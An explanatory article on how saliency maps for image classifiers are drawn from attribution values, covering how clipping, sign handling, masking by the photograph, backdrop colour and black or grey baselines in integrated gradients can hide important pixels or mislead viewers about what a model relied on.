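# Masking, clipping and thresholding in saliency pictures, and what they do to faithfulness

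## How attribution numbers become a saliency picture

A saliency picture shows which pixels of a photograph most influenced the output of an image classifier, a program that sorts photographs into categories such as "gazelle" or "fireboat". The picture is made from attributions, which are numbers that measure how much each pixel, or each colour channel of a pixel, influenced one of the classifier's outputs. A photograph 1,024 pixels on a side has about a million pixels, which gives too many numbers to read directly. Software therefore converts them to brightness or colour, and the viewer sees only the resulting picture.

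Saliency pictures are among the dominant forms of explanation in computer vision, but critics have repeatedly questioned how far to trust them, according to *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026). Much of that criticism concerns the attribution numbers. *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* (Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) instead examines how those numbers are drawn, and finds that naive pictures may misrepresent the attributions and sometimes mislead the person making a decision.

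### What the classifier computes

An image classifier receives a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel, for red, green and blue. A neural network applies a long series of multiplications, additions and simple cut-offs to these numbers and produces one score for each category. The category with the highest score is the network's answer. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) write the score for class c on image x as S_c(x) in *SmoothGrad*. An attribution always concerns one of these scores, usually the highest.

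The output being attributed can be a class's raw score or its probability. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used the raw score, because the probability of "gazelle" can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues chose the probability because this dependence on other classes reflects why the model picked one label over the others. Two pictures labelled "gazelle" may therefore be based on slightly different quantities, even before any colours are chosen.

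### From scores to attributions

The derivative of the score with respect to a pixel is the ratio of the change in the score to a very small change in that pixel, with all other pixels held fixed. The gradient is the list of these derivatives for every pixel, and a single backward pass through the network computes it. Simonyan and colleagues motivate its use with a linear model, in which the score is a weighted sum of pixel values plus a constant, so the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient.

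Three attribution methods come up repeatedly in what follows:

- The plain gradient: a pixel's attribution is the derivative of the score with respect to that pixel. Simonyan and colleagues used its magnitude.
- Gradient times input: the derivative multiplied by the pixel's own value, which Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, describe as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero.
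- Integrated gradients: the pixel's difference from a baseline, multiplied by the average derivative along the straight path of images from that baseline to the photograph. The baseline is a reference image, often black, that stands for the absence of input. The method comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*.

If a linear model has a weight of 3 on a pixel whose value is 0.5, the plain gradient for that pixel is 3, while gradient times input and integrated gradients from a baseline of zero both give 1.5. The plain gradient measures how sensitive the score is to the pixel, and the other two methods measure how much the pixel contributes to the score, so they can rank pixels differently.

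The last two methods, gradient times input and integrated gradients, also give different results on curved functions. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 its gradient is 0, so gradient times input is also 0, even though x is the only input and the output has changed. Integrated gradients averages the slope over the path from 0 to 2, which gives one half, and multiplies it by the distance of 2. The attribution is therefore 1, the full change in the output. In general, the attributions from integrated gradients add up to the difference between the output at the image and the output at the baseline.

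Among the many other methods, some cover parts of the image and measure how the output changes. Grad-CAM scores coarse regions in a late layer of the network and enlarges the result to fit the image. *Saliency Maps*, a textbook chapter, explains that all these methods produce a relevance value for each pixel.

### The steps from numbers to picture

Take a pixel whose attributions are 6 for red, −1 for green and 3 for blue. A typical drawing routine handles it as follows.

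1. Combine the colour channels. Adding the three gives 8.
2. Handle the sign. The routine may take the absolute value, drop negative values, or keep both signs for a two-colour display. Here the 8 stays 8.
3. Clip. Any value above a cap comes down to the cap. With a cap of 10 this pixel is unaffected, while a pixel at 40 falls to 10. The cap is usually a percentile of the image's own attributions.
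4. Rescale to between 0 and 1. Dividing by 10 gives 0.8. This is the pixel's value m in the importance mask, the grid of rescaled attributions.
5. Draw. In a heatmap, m selects a colour from a scale. An overlay lays a translucent heatmap over the photograph, often a grey version of it. A masked image multiplies the photograph by the mask, so that a pixel with brightness 150 appears at 120.

The third step, capping the largest values, is usually necessary in practice. Smilkov and colleagues observed that a few pixels have gradients far above the average, and that without a cap the map may come out almost entirely black.

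The order of the first two steps varies, and it changes the result. Adding the channels and then taking the absolute value gives 8 for the pixel above. Taking absolute values first gives 10, and *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) uses this rule for the plain gradient. Simonyan and colleagues kept only the largest magnitude among the channels, which would give 6. None of these is a mistake, but readers can't tell from the caption "gradient saliency map" which one was used.

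Recent papers sometimes document these steps. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, sum the signed channels, clip magnitudes at the 99.5th percentile so that isolated spikes do not flatten the contrast, and normalise each map separately. They draw every map twice, once in red and blue on white to show sign, and once as magnitude alone, on a scale from purple to yellow with a faint grey copy of the photograph. Brain imaging uses more processing steps. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) takes absolute values, blurs the map over 4 millimetres, scales it to its 99th percentile and then tries a series of thresholds, from no cut-off up to one that keeps only the top 1 per cent. It discards the sign on purpose, because its reference masks record where the relevant signal is but not whether it raises or lowers the output.

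Software offers these choices as a few settings. Captum, a library for explaining neural networks, can draw a heatmap, a heatmap blended with the photograph, a masked image, or an image with "alpha scaling", in which the attribution sets each pixel's transparency. It also has four ways to treat the sign of the attributions. Seldon documents a similar set of modes and warns that masked images and alpha scaling cannot represent signed values. Seldon's default is to show the absolute value.

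A single paper can draw attributions in more than one way. When Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients, they masked ordinary photographs by multiplying them by the attributions. For a photograph of a retina, they instead used a grey overlay with positive values in green and negative values in red. The overlay showed that the interior of a lesion counted against the prediction while its edge counted in favour, which a masked image could not have shown.

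### Why some steps lose information

A step is invertible if someone who has only the result can work back to what went in. Where two different inputs lead to the same result, nobody can. Payne, Patrick and Fernandez, in *Visualizing and Generalizing Integrated Attributions*, go through the usual drawing routine on this basis. They class the absolute value, the merging of channels and the clipping of extremes as compression, which loses information. Multiplication by the photograph they class as noise, because it brings in information from outside the attribution. Each step has its own pairs of inputs that the viewer cannot tell apart:

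| Step | Two different inputs | Shared result |
|---|---|---|
| Add the colour channels | (6, −1, 3) and (8, 0, 0) | 8 |
| Take the absolute value | 8 and −8 | 8 |
| Clip at 10 | 15 and 40 | 10 |
| Divide by the cap | 8 with a cap of 10; 80 with a cap of 100 | 0.8 |
| Multiply by the photograph | mask 0.8 on brightness 150; mask 0.6 on brightness 200 | 120 |

Visualisation researchers are familiar with the problem of different data producing the same picture. *An Algebraic Process for Visualization Design* (Kindlmann and Scheidegger, 2014) has a principle against it, called unambiguous data depiction. *Algebraic Visualization Design for Pedagogy* calls a change in the data that leaves the picture unchanged a "confuser".

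The losses in the table are not equally serious, because two of them can be at least partly reversed. Dividing by the cap preserves the order and ratios of the values that survived clipping, and a numbered colour bar would let a viewer recover their original magnitudes. A viewer with the original photograph could in principle undo the multiplication by dividing by the photograph, except where it is black and the product is zero whatever the mask. The losses in the other three rows can't be reversed, even by a later step. For example, once a routine has taken absolute values, a red and blue colour scale can't show which values were negative.

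Designers accept some of this knowingly. Payne and colleagues concede that people often could not make out the picture without clipping and rescaling, and ask only that authors record each transformation carefully. *Designing for Disclosure in Data Visualizations* (Mehta, Kindlmann and Kale, 2025), an analysis of 425 examples of visualisation techniques, points out that transforming data can reveal and hide information, and that the hiding may be deliberate or a side effect of another choice. In saliency pictures it is often a side effect. A researcher may choose the masked image because it looks sharp, without having decided to discard the attributions' sign.

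### Three ways an explanation can confuse

Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues give three reasons why the bright areas in a saliency picture of a retina might make no sense to a doctor. The model may reason differently from the doctor, the attribution may distort what the model does, or the picture may distort the attribution.

Their own work includes a likely example of the first. A network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, gave weight to a notch in the photograph that is not a sign of the disease. They suspected that certain makes of camera had supplied a disproportionate share of certain cases, which would make the notch predictive in the training data but not in the clinic. If so, the odd picture correctly showed what the network was using, and the model or its data needed repair.

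The flat function above is an example of the second. The output depends entirely on x, but the plain gradient at x = 2 is zero. The fix is to use a different attribution method.

Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues computed integrated gradients for a photograph that a network had labelled "fireboat" and made brightness proportional to the positive attributions. The picture showed the water jets on the left of the scene but not the jets on the right or the structure of the boat. Most of the attribution lay in pixels too dim to see, so a viewer could easily have concluded that the boat had not affected the label. Clipping the attributions made more of them visible.

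It is hard to tell from the picture alone whether a feature comes from the model, the attribution method or the way the picture was made. Smilkov and colleagues were unsure whether the scattered bright dots in gradient maps are pixels the network really depends on or an artefact of using the gradient. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan reported that no empirical test they could think of separated a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method. Distortion by the picture can be checked directly, because the attributions and the finished image are both on the computer and can be compared. It ought to be checked first, if only because it is much easier to rule out.

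### Faithful to what?

The word "faithful" covers two different relations. The first, and the usual sense in the research literature, is faithfulness to the model, which is how well the attributions describe what the model's output depended on. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, says an explanation should mark every region that substantially influences the output, and no others. It also notes that this can't be established by looking at the map alone. Researchers therefore remove or restore the highest-scoring pixels and measure how the output changes.

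Faithfulness to the attribution is how well the picture conveys the order, size and sign of the numbers. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues borrow a standard for it from Edward Tufte, a writer on statistical graphics. His principle of graphical integrity is that what a viewer sees should be proportional to the numbers behind it, so a feature with twice the attribution should look twice as bright. They accept that no picture will be exactly proportional, because people don't perceive brightness linearly.

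A picture can show an attribution accurately even when the attribution is wrong. If the plain gradient is zero at a point where the input matters, a black pixel shows that zero correctly, but the attribution still misses the input's importance. A picture can also misrepresent a good attribution, as the fireboat picture may well have done. Good results on the usual tests of attributions don't carry over to the pictures. Kavak and Wachinger computed nine measures of attribution quality from the attributions themselves, and clipped the values only when drawing the figures. A sensible-looking picture is little reassurance either, since Payne and colleagues show that multiplying a map by its photograph makes the result resemble the photograph, whatever the attributions were.

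### A hundred-pixel example

The later arithmetic uses an invented image of 100 pixels, each with a single positive attribution. One pixel has an attribution of 100, nine have 20 each, and the remaining ninety have 2 each. The total is 100 + 180 + 180 = 460.

The proportions here are made up, but real attributions have a similar distribution. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues found that they span a large range and have a long tail, with a few very high values and many small ones that together make up much of the total.

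## Multiplying the image by an importance mask

In a masked image, each pixel's displayed brightness D is its brightness x in the photograph, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, multiplied by its value m in the importance mask:

D = m · x

In a colour photograph, the same m multiplies the red, green and blue values, which dims the pixel without changing its hue. D depends on x as much as on m, so the bright areas are not always the important ones, though viewers tend to read them that way. Where x is 0, D is also 0, so a black pixel looks the same whether its attribution is zero or the highest in the image.

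### Why black objects disappear

Suppose an image shows a black ball on a white background, and the attribution method correctly gives the ball the highest importance. A ball pixel with brightness 10 and a mask value of 1 appears at 10, while a background pixel with brightness 250 and a mask value of 0.2 appears at 50. The background therefore looks five times as bright as the ball, even though it is only a fifth as important. Smilkov and colleagues used a black ball on white to criticise multiplication inside an attribution method, and the arithmetic is the same when multiplication is used only to draw the picture.

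In the hundred-pixel example, dividing by the maximum turns the attributions of 100, 20 and 2 into the same mask values of 1, 0.2 and 0.02. If the top pixel lies on the ball and the others on the white background, the top pixel appears at a brightness of 10 and the nine middling pixels at 50. Even the ninety least important pixels appear at 5, half as bright as the top one.

For any two pixels, the first looks brighter than the second only if m₁/m₂ is greater than x₂/x₁. Here x₂/x₁ is 250/10, so the ball would need more than 25 times the background's importance to look brighter. Since m cannot exceed 1, the background's importance would have to be below 0.04.

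In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) describe a widely used network that detected a cow in a picture of several sheep. Their importance map traced the "cow" score to the one black sheep, and the error was easy to see because they drew the map as a heatmap, with red for high importance. Multiplying the picture by the map would have made the error harder to see, because it would have darkened the white sheep and left the black one about as dark as its surroundings. A dark mole on pale skin poses the same problem. A mole with brightness 40 and full importance stays at 40, while skin with brightness 200 appears brighter, at 50, with a mask value of only 0.25.

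### Changing the backdrop

Black is only one possible backdrop, the colour that shows where the mask is 0. With a backdrop of brightness b, the displayed value is a weighted average of the photograph and the backdrop:

D = m · x + (1 − m) · b

Setting b to 0 gives back the simple product. Subtracting b from both sides gives

D − b = m · (x − b)

The left side is the difference between the displayed pixel and the backdrop. It equals the importance multiplied by the difference between the original pixel and the backdrop, so a pixel of the backdrop's colour never stands out, however important it is. A white backdrop makes the black ball visible but makes important white pixels hard to see. An important, nearly white pixel (x = 250, m = 1) is displayed only 5 away from white, while an unimportant dark one (x = 10, m = 0.2) is displayed 49 away.

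The table gives the difference from the backdrop for these pixels and for an important mid-grey one.

| Backdrop | Important dark pixel (x = 10, m = 1) | Unimportant white pixel (x = 250, m = 0.2) | Important white pixel (x = 250, m = 1) | Unimportant dark pixel (x = 10, m = 0.2) | Important grey pixel (x = 128, m = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 10 | 50 | 250 | 2 | 128 |
| White (255) | 245 | 1 | 5 | 49 | 127 |
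| Mid-grey (128) | 118 | 24 | 122 | 24 | 0 |

Mid-grey ranks the dark and white pixels correctly in both situations, but it moves the failure to grey objects. It also halves the greatest contrast available, since no pixel can differ from 128 by more than 128. It may be a sensible choice for a photograph known to contain little grey, but would be a poor one for pictures of roads, concrete or elephants.

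A strongly coloured backdrop such as magenta hides fewer important pixels, because a pixel vanishes only if it matches the backdrop in all three colour channels, and few photographs contain much pure magenta (full red and blue, no green). Among fully important pixels, a white one differs from magenta by 255 in one channel, a black one by 255 in two and a pure green one by 255 in all three. All of them stay visible, but they stand out by different amounts despite being equally important, so the viewer can't rank importance by contrast. Such backdrops are rarely used, perhaps because the result is ugly.

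### Edges that belong to the photograph

Masking also brings the photograph's own edges into the picture. If every pixel in a region has a mask value of 0.5 and the photograph's brightness changes from 20 to 220 partway across, the masked image changes from 10 to 110 at the same place. A viewer sees a sharp boundary and may conclude that the model relied on it, although the attributions are equal on both sides. Masking can also hide a real boundary in the attributions if the mask value falls where the brightness rises, because the two changes can cancel.

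For two neighbouring pixels on a backdrop b, the displayed difference splits exactly into two parts:

D₁ − D₂ = m̄ · (x₁ − x₂) + (x̄ − b) · (m₁ − m₂)

Here m̄ and x̄ are the averages over the two pixels. The first part comes from an edge in the photograph and the second from an edge in the mask, and the viewer sees only their sum. The backdrop appears only in the second part, so changing its colour can make the mask's edges easier or harder to see, but no solid colour removes the photograph's edges.

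Payne and colleagues call such pictures extremely misleading. They based this objection on a made-up attribution, a test pattern of positive and negative values, which they multiplied by a hypothetical input image. Because they knew the pattern, they could see that the multiplication had removed much of it. They still accept masks where the attributions yield an unambiguous one, provided that authors take care to avoid "the misinterpretation of input features as attribution results".

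Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *SketchXplain*, measured how closely several kinds of explanation for a network that recognises facial expressions resembled the original photograph. They scored the resemblance with neural networks trained to compare images. The closest match was the "salient photo", their name for the face with its less important regions masked out. They had expected this, because the salient photo keeps the photograph's pixels, and they describe the effect as a leak that gives masked photographs an unfair advantage over other explanations.

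A sharp, recognisable picture can therefore make a poor attribution look good. In *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019) argue that multiplying the gradient by the input, which they treat as a kind of post-processing, artificially enhances the picture. They report numerous failures in existing methods after removing this step. They are criticising attributions that already contain the pixel value, but multiplying a map by the photograph for display can make a weak map look better in the same way.

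The leak also complicates comparisons between methods. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan judged integrated gradients "better at reflecting distinctive features of the input image" than gradients taken at the image itself. They based this on pictures in which they had multiplied both by the image. That treated the two methods equally, but some of the distinctive features would have appeared with almost any mask.

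### Blurring, fading and patterns

The backdrop can also be a blurred copy of the photograph, so that important areas stay sharp and the rest is blurred. If x̃ is the blurred value at a pixel, then D − x̃ = m · (x − x̃), so the mask is invisible wherever blurring changes nothing, as in clear sky or on a blank wall. If the blur averages over a window 51 pixels wide, any point more than 25 pixels inside a uniformly black ball looks the same at every mask value. The ball's importance would show only at its rim and in any surface texture.

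The mask can fade colour instead of brightness by blending each pixel with a grey version of itself. A reddish pixel of (200, 50, 50) has an average of 100, so at m = 0.5 it appears as (150, 75, 75), halfway to grey. This method fails on black, white and grey objects, which have no colour to lose, so it is useless for X-rays and other greyscale images.

Blurring and fading have one clear advantage over darkening because they keep the black ball and the scene around it visible. The viewer can't tell how important the ball is with any of the three methods, but darkening also hides the ball itself against the black backdrop.

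A chequered backdrop, like the one image editors use to indicate transparency, works on a different principle. Suppose that its squares alternate between black and white, and that x and m are about the same across two neighbouring squares. The two squares then differ in the finished picture by

(1 − m) · 255

The difference between the squares no longer depends on the photograph's brightness. The chequered pattern vanishes on the fully important black ball, and on the white background, where m = 0.2, the squares differ by 204. The strength of the pattern therefore shows importance for objects of any colour. The method works only over areas at least a few squares wide, and a zebra or a tiled floor would be hard to read. The pattern is also distracting, and viewers may find its strength harder to judge than an ordinary scale of brightness.

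### Recovering the mask from two pictures

The calculation behind the chequered backdrop becomes exact when the software draws the whole masked image twice, once on black and once on white. At each pixel the two values are

D_black = m · x

D_white = m · x + (1 − m) · 255

Subtracting the masked image on black, D_black, from the one on white, D_white, gives (1 − m) · 255, so m = 1 − (D_white − D_black)/255. In the ball example, the white background pixel has a value of 50 on black and 254 on white. The difference of 204 gives m = 0.2, and dividing 50 by 0.2 recovers the original brightness of 250. The ball pixel is 10 in both pictures, so its mask value is 1. This method also recovers the mask value of a black pixel, which is impossible from a single masked image on black.

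Using two backdrops is also more precise for dark pixels than dividing a single masked image by the original photograph. Rounding to whole brightness levels can shift each displayed value by up to half a level. At x = 10, this can change m by up to 0.05 when dividing by the photograph. With two backdrops, the error is at most 1/255, or about 0.004, at any brightness. Heavy image compression would increase both errors.

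Film technicians use this calculation to cut an actor out of a coloured background. One shot gives three measurements per pixel (red, green and blue), but there are four unknowns: the actor's three colour values and transparency. A second shot against a different background provides enough measurements to solve for all four.

Readers can roughly interpret the pair by eye. Areas that look the same in both pictures are important, and areas that turn from black to white are not. Intermediate values are harder to judge. The pair is most useful to readers who want to check published figures but don't have the attributions. Anyone who has the attributions would do better to draw m directly as a heatmap.

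### Masked images in current software

In 2017, *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, a post on the Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, presented integrated gradients to a wider audience with pictures of this kind. It summed the absolute attributions of the three colour channels and used the result as a "(soft) window" over the photograph, which dimmed unimportant pixels. The post says other displays would probably work just as well.

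With a black baseline, the pixel value enters the picture twice, first through integrated gradients and again when the image is multiplied by the mask. If two grey pixels have the same average gradient and brightnesses of 50 and 200, the brighter one has four times the attribution but appears sixteen times as bright in the picture. Only the extra factor of four from the multiplication is a distortion, since the other is already in the attribution.

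Captum still offers a masked image, though its default is a heatmap. The current code multiplies the photograph by the normalised attributions and drops any fraction from the result. A pixel with brightness 10 can therefore take only the eleven whole values from 0 to 10, and a pixel with brightness 1 turns black at every mask value below 1. The code raises an error if the user asks for positive and negative attributions together, in this mode or in alpha scaling.

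In alpha scaling, where m sets the transparency, the plotting library blends the photograph with whatever lies behind it. This is usually a white plotting area, so white objects disappear into the background, as black ones do in the other mode. If the user exports the result as an array of numbers, the photograph and the transparency remain separate, and the backdrop depends on the program that displays them. The same export can therefore look different on a light and a dark web page.

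Captum can also draw several modes side by side with a single command. If the masked image and alpha scaling modes use the same sign and clipping, a reader can recover m from the resulting black and white pair.

Google Cloud's *Vertex AI V1 API* also offers a black mask. It lists four ways to display the original image under the attributions: not at all, in colour, in grey, and with "MASK_BLACK", which is meant to reveal the predictive parts and hide the rest. There is no white equivalent. Google does not seem to promote the mask, since the sample settings in Google Cloud's *Configure visualization settings for AutoML image classification* use the grey overlay. Google Cloud deprecated the whole explanation service in March 2026, plans to shut it down on 16 March 2027, and suggests open-source explanation libraries instead.

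### The case for masking

People keep using masked images because the highlighted part of the picture stays visible. A bare heatmap of a face might have a bright patch near the bottom, and the viewer has to work out whether it covers the mouth or the chin, whereas a masked image would show the mouth.

The 2017 blog post shows why this can matter. It examines photographs that a network had labelled wrongly, including two where the cause of the error was not apparent from the photograph alone. The masked images showed blurry shapes that seemed to resemble a walking stick and a vacuum cleaner, the objects the network had wrongly named. A person has to see the shape as well as its position to recognise such a resemblance.

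Zhang and colleagues found a similar benefit in interviews with 19 people aged 19 to 25, who thought aloud while identifying expressions from different pictures. The salient photo let them check whether the regions they had relied on matched the highlighted ones. One participant felt sure of an answer because the AI had highlighted "the curvy mouth". Participants generally found saliency maps without the photograph unhelpful, and one complained of seeing no "semantics about the face or the expression".

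This is decent evidence that people want to see the photograph, but weaker evidence for masking, since an overlay also shows the photograph. Participants had to name the expression, which is easier when part of the face is visible, whether or not the mask is accurate. A participant who is reassured by recognising the mouth also hasn't checked how its importance compares with that of, say, a dark eyebrow, which a black background would have made harder to see.

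Masking is most defensible for showing what lies in a region that the attributions clearly single out, when the object there differs strongly from the backdrop. It is a poor way to compare amounts of importance. Placing the unmasked photograph beside the masked one is easy and at least lets the viewer notice dark objects that have disappeared.

### Masks fed to a model

Many papers on masking concern images meant for a classifier rather than a person. Petsiuk and colleagues multiply a photograph by many random masks, run the classifier on each result, and average the masks, giving more weight to those that produced a high score. The formula is again m · x. A bad backdrop in a picture for people makes the display less faithful to the attribution, but here it changes the scores used to calculate the attribution, and so makes the attribution less faithful to the model.

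Classifiers can treat the area a mask blanks out, and its outline, as part of the scene. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a network may mistake an oval piece of a photograph on a plain canvas for a balloon. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) shows a specially constructed mask that barely changes a photograph of a tabby cat but stops the classifier from recognising the cat. According to *PAMI* (2023), filling most of an image with black or white moves it away from the images the classifier associates with its class and makes the predictions unstable.

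The usual remedy is a blurred background. *Group-CAM* (2021) fills the hidden regions from a heavily blurred copy of the image to avoid sharp boundaries. It scores each mask by how much the revealed region raises the class's score above the score for the blurred copy alone. Blurring is not always the best choice, even for models. Petsiuk and colleagues start from a blurred image when they add pixels back, but use a constant colour when they delete them, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

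These are reasons to blur an image before giving it to a classifier, and they have no bearing on whether a person can read importance from a blurred display. A masked image made for people also does not show what the classifier received, which was normally the whole photograph. Black objects cause trouble in both settings, because removing pixels by blackening them leaves a black object unchanged.

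## Multiplying by pixel values inside the attribution method

An important black object can also be missing from a plain heatmap, which isn't multiplied by the photograph. Some attribution methods multiply by the pixel's value in their own formula, so a black pixel has an attribution of zero before the heatmap is drawn. The heatmap shows that zero correctly, but the attribution itself may not be faithful to the model.

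The black ball on white that Smilkov and colleagues described is a case of this. If the software encodes black as 0, a method that multiplies gradients by pixel values never highlights the ball, even when the classifier has recognised it correctly. Gradient times input gives pixel i the attribution

aᵢ = xᵢ · gᵢ

where xᵢ is the pixel's brightness, now on a scale from 0 to 1, and gᵢ is the derivative of the score with respect to it. At xᵢ = 0 the product is zero however steep the derivative. Nearly black pixels fare little better. A ball pixel with a brightness of 0.04 and a derivative of −5 gets −0.2, while a white background pixel with a derivative of only 0.3 gets 0.3.

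### Integrated gradients and the baseline colour

Integrated gradients replaces the pixel's value with its difference from the baseline x′. For a network with output F, the attribution of pixel i is

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α is the position on the path, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph, and the integral is the average derivative. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) calls the first factor "Delta" and the second "Cumulated Gradients". Wherever the photograph matches the baseline, Delta is zero, so the attribution is too. With a black baseline, Delta is the pixel's brightness.

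An invented detector with two pixels shows the consequence. Let x₁ be the ball, x₂ the background, and the score

F = x₂ · (1 − x₁)

A black ball on white (x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1) scores 1. Turning the ball white or the background black brings the score down to 0, so both pixels matter equally. On the path from a black baseline, the ball stays at 0 while the background rises from 0 to 1. The derivative for the ball is −x₂, which averages −0.5, but Delta is 0 and the ball gets nothing. The derivative for the background is 1 throughout and Delta is 1, so the background gets all the credit. Other baselines divide it differently:

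| Baseline | Ball | Background | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pixels black | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both pixels white | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both pixels mid-grey | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| White ball on black | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), an interactive article, demonstrates the same problem on a real network. With a black baseline, the attributions for a correctly labelled killer whale leave out the black parts of the whale. If the reader picks another baseline colour, pixels of that colour are left out instead. The article also gives the example of a hypothetical medical model that takes a patient's blood sugar level as input. A level of zero would be fatal, but with a baseline of zero it gets no importance.

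The problem is well known, but the black baseline is still common. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) lists the problem as a deficiency of integrated gradients. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), which traces concepts in vision models back to pixels, uses a uniformly black baseline without comment.

### Where the factor comes from

The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) follows from the chain rule. When α rises by a small amount dα, pixel i changes by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) dα, and the score changes by the sum, over all pixels, of each derivative times that pixel's change. Adding up these changes from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the whole difference in score:

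Σ aᵢ = F(x) − F(x′)

This property is called completeness. It depends on the factor because a derivative is the change in score per unit of brightness, so it must be multiplied by a change in brightness before it can be added up as score.

Software approximates the integral by averaging the derivative over a series of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5 per cent of the true difference, and they advise checking this and adding steps if the gap is larger. This check can catch numerical error, but it can't detect an object missing from the attributions. In the two-pixel example, the attributions from a black baseline add up to exactly 1, the correct total, even though the ball's attribution is zero.

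### Black squares, sunglasses and grey owls

To show that a method has missed something important, a researcher needs to know what the network relied on, which is rarely possible with ordinary photographs. Brocki and Chung (2020), in *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps*, therefore built a task with only one useful clue. They took 4,000 images from a subset of ImageNet and put a black square on 2,000 of them, chosen at random, so the rest of each photograph was unrelated to the answer. They trained a small network with three convolutional layers to tell which images had a square, and it reached 99.8 per cent accuracy on test images.

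They tested Rectified Gradient, which Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) had proposed in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* to get cleaner maps. It works backwards through the network like an ordinary gradient calculation, but at each unit it multiplies the activation by the incoming gradient and blocks the gradient if the product is below a threshold. At the end it multiplies the remaining gradient by the pixel values and keeps the positive results. This last step treats pixel values like activations, although an activation of zero generally means that a unit has not responded, while a pixel value of zero means black.

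Every Rectified Gradient score inside the black square was exactly zero. When Brocki and Chung left out the final multiplication by pixel values and changed nothing else, the square stood out. The zeros follow from the formula, but the experiment also showed that they covered the region the network must have used. The network may have responded mainly to the square's border, but the inner side of the border is black too, so it also scored zero.

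Their second case used photographs of faces and a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. The network had no "eyeglasses" output to attribute, so they scored how closely a face's compressed form matched a direction representing eyeglasses. For people in sunglasses, Rectified Gradient highlighted the area around the dark lenses but not the lenses. Without the multiplication by pixel values, it highlighted the lenses.

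The third case shows that the problem also affects grey pixels. Many networks receive pixel values rescaled from the range 0 to 255 to the range −0.5 to 0.5, so zero stands for mid-grey (127.5 on the original scale). Brocki and Chung ran a standard ImageNet classifier on photographs of great grey owls, and Rectified Gradient suppressed the grey plumage. Again, the version without the multiplication showed the birds better. The sunglasses and the owls are weaker evidence than the squares, because nobody knows for certain which pixels those networks relied on, but they show that the effect also occurs in ordinary photographs.

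The owls also show that "zero baseline" is ambiguous in a caption, because it means a black image for one network and a grey one for another, depending on how the software prepared the pixels. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that many gradient implementations use an all-zero reference, and propose a ten-item checklist for stating the assumptions behind attributions. For pictures, a caption would be clearer if it named the baseline's colour.

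### The case for keeping the factor

The main defence of multiplying by pixel values is that it measures a pixel's contribution to the score rather than the score's sensitivity to the pixel. In a linear model, the product of weight and pixel value, w · x, is exactly what a pixel adds to the score. A black pixel with a large weight adds nothing, even though the score is sensitive to it. Statisticians routinely inspect linear models this way, and the Unofficial Google Data Science Blog presented integrated gradients as an extension of the practice to deep networks. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls methods that multiply by the input "global", because they describe a feature's effect relative to a baseline, and methods that don't "local", because they describe the response to a tiny change.

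Defenders can also say that the zeros are intended, because a pixel that matches the baseline is absent by definition and should get no credit. Sundararajan and colleagues chose a black baseline for object recognition because a black image contains no objects and the network's score for it is close to zero. They acknowledged that a noise image would also qualify, but said black may give cleaner pictures of edges.

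The mathematical argument for the factor is strong, but it does not favour any particular baseline, because completeness holds for all of them. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients is the only method with its properties. They prove new uniqueness results, including that it is the only method satisfying linearity, completeness and two further conditions. Neither these results nor completeness itself implies that a black pixel represents the absence of information.

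A one-pixel darkness detector shows how much the attribution depends on that choice. Suppose its score is 3 − 3x, where x is brightness, so that a black pixel scores 3 and a white one 0. In this form, the black pixel contributes −3 · 0 = 0, and the whole score is attributed to the constant. If we use darkness, d = 1 − x, the same score becomes 3d, and the black pixel contributes 3. The function is the same in both cases, and only the color assigned the value zero has changed. Checking that the baseline scores near zero, as Sundararajan and colleagues advise, would expose the problem here, because an all-black image scores 3. The check would not help with the two-pixel detector, which gives an all-black image a score of 0.

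### Objections to the factor

Singla and colleagues accept the linear argument but still oppose the multiplication, partly because its result depends on how pixels are encoded. Two networks can give the same answer to every photograph even if one takes pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other takes values from −0.5 to 0.5, with its constants adjusted to match. Their gradients are equal, but gradient times input differs. For a black pixel with a derivative of −2, the product is 0 in the first network and 1 in the second. Integrated gradients avoids this problem if both calculations use the same baseline colour, because the difference between two colours doesn't change when both shift by the same amount.

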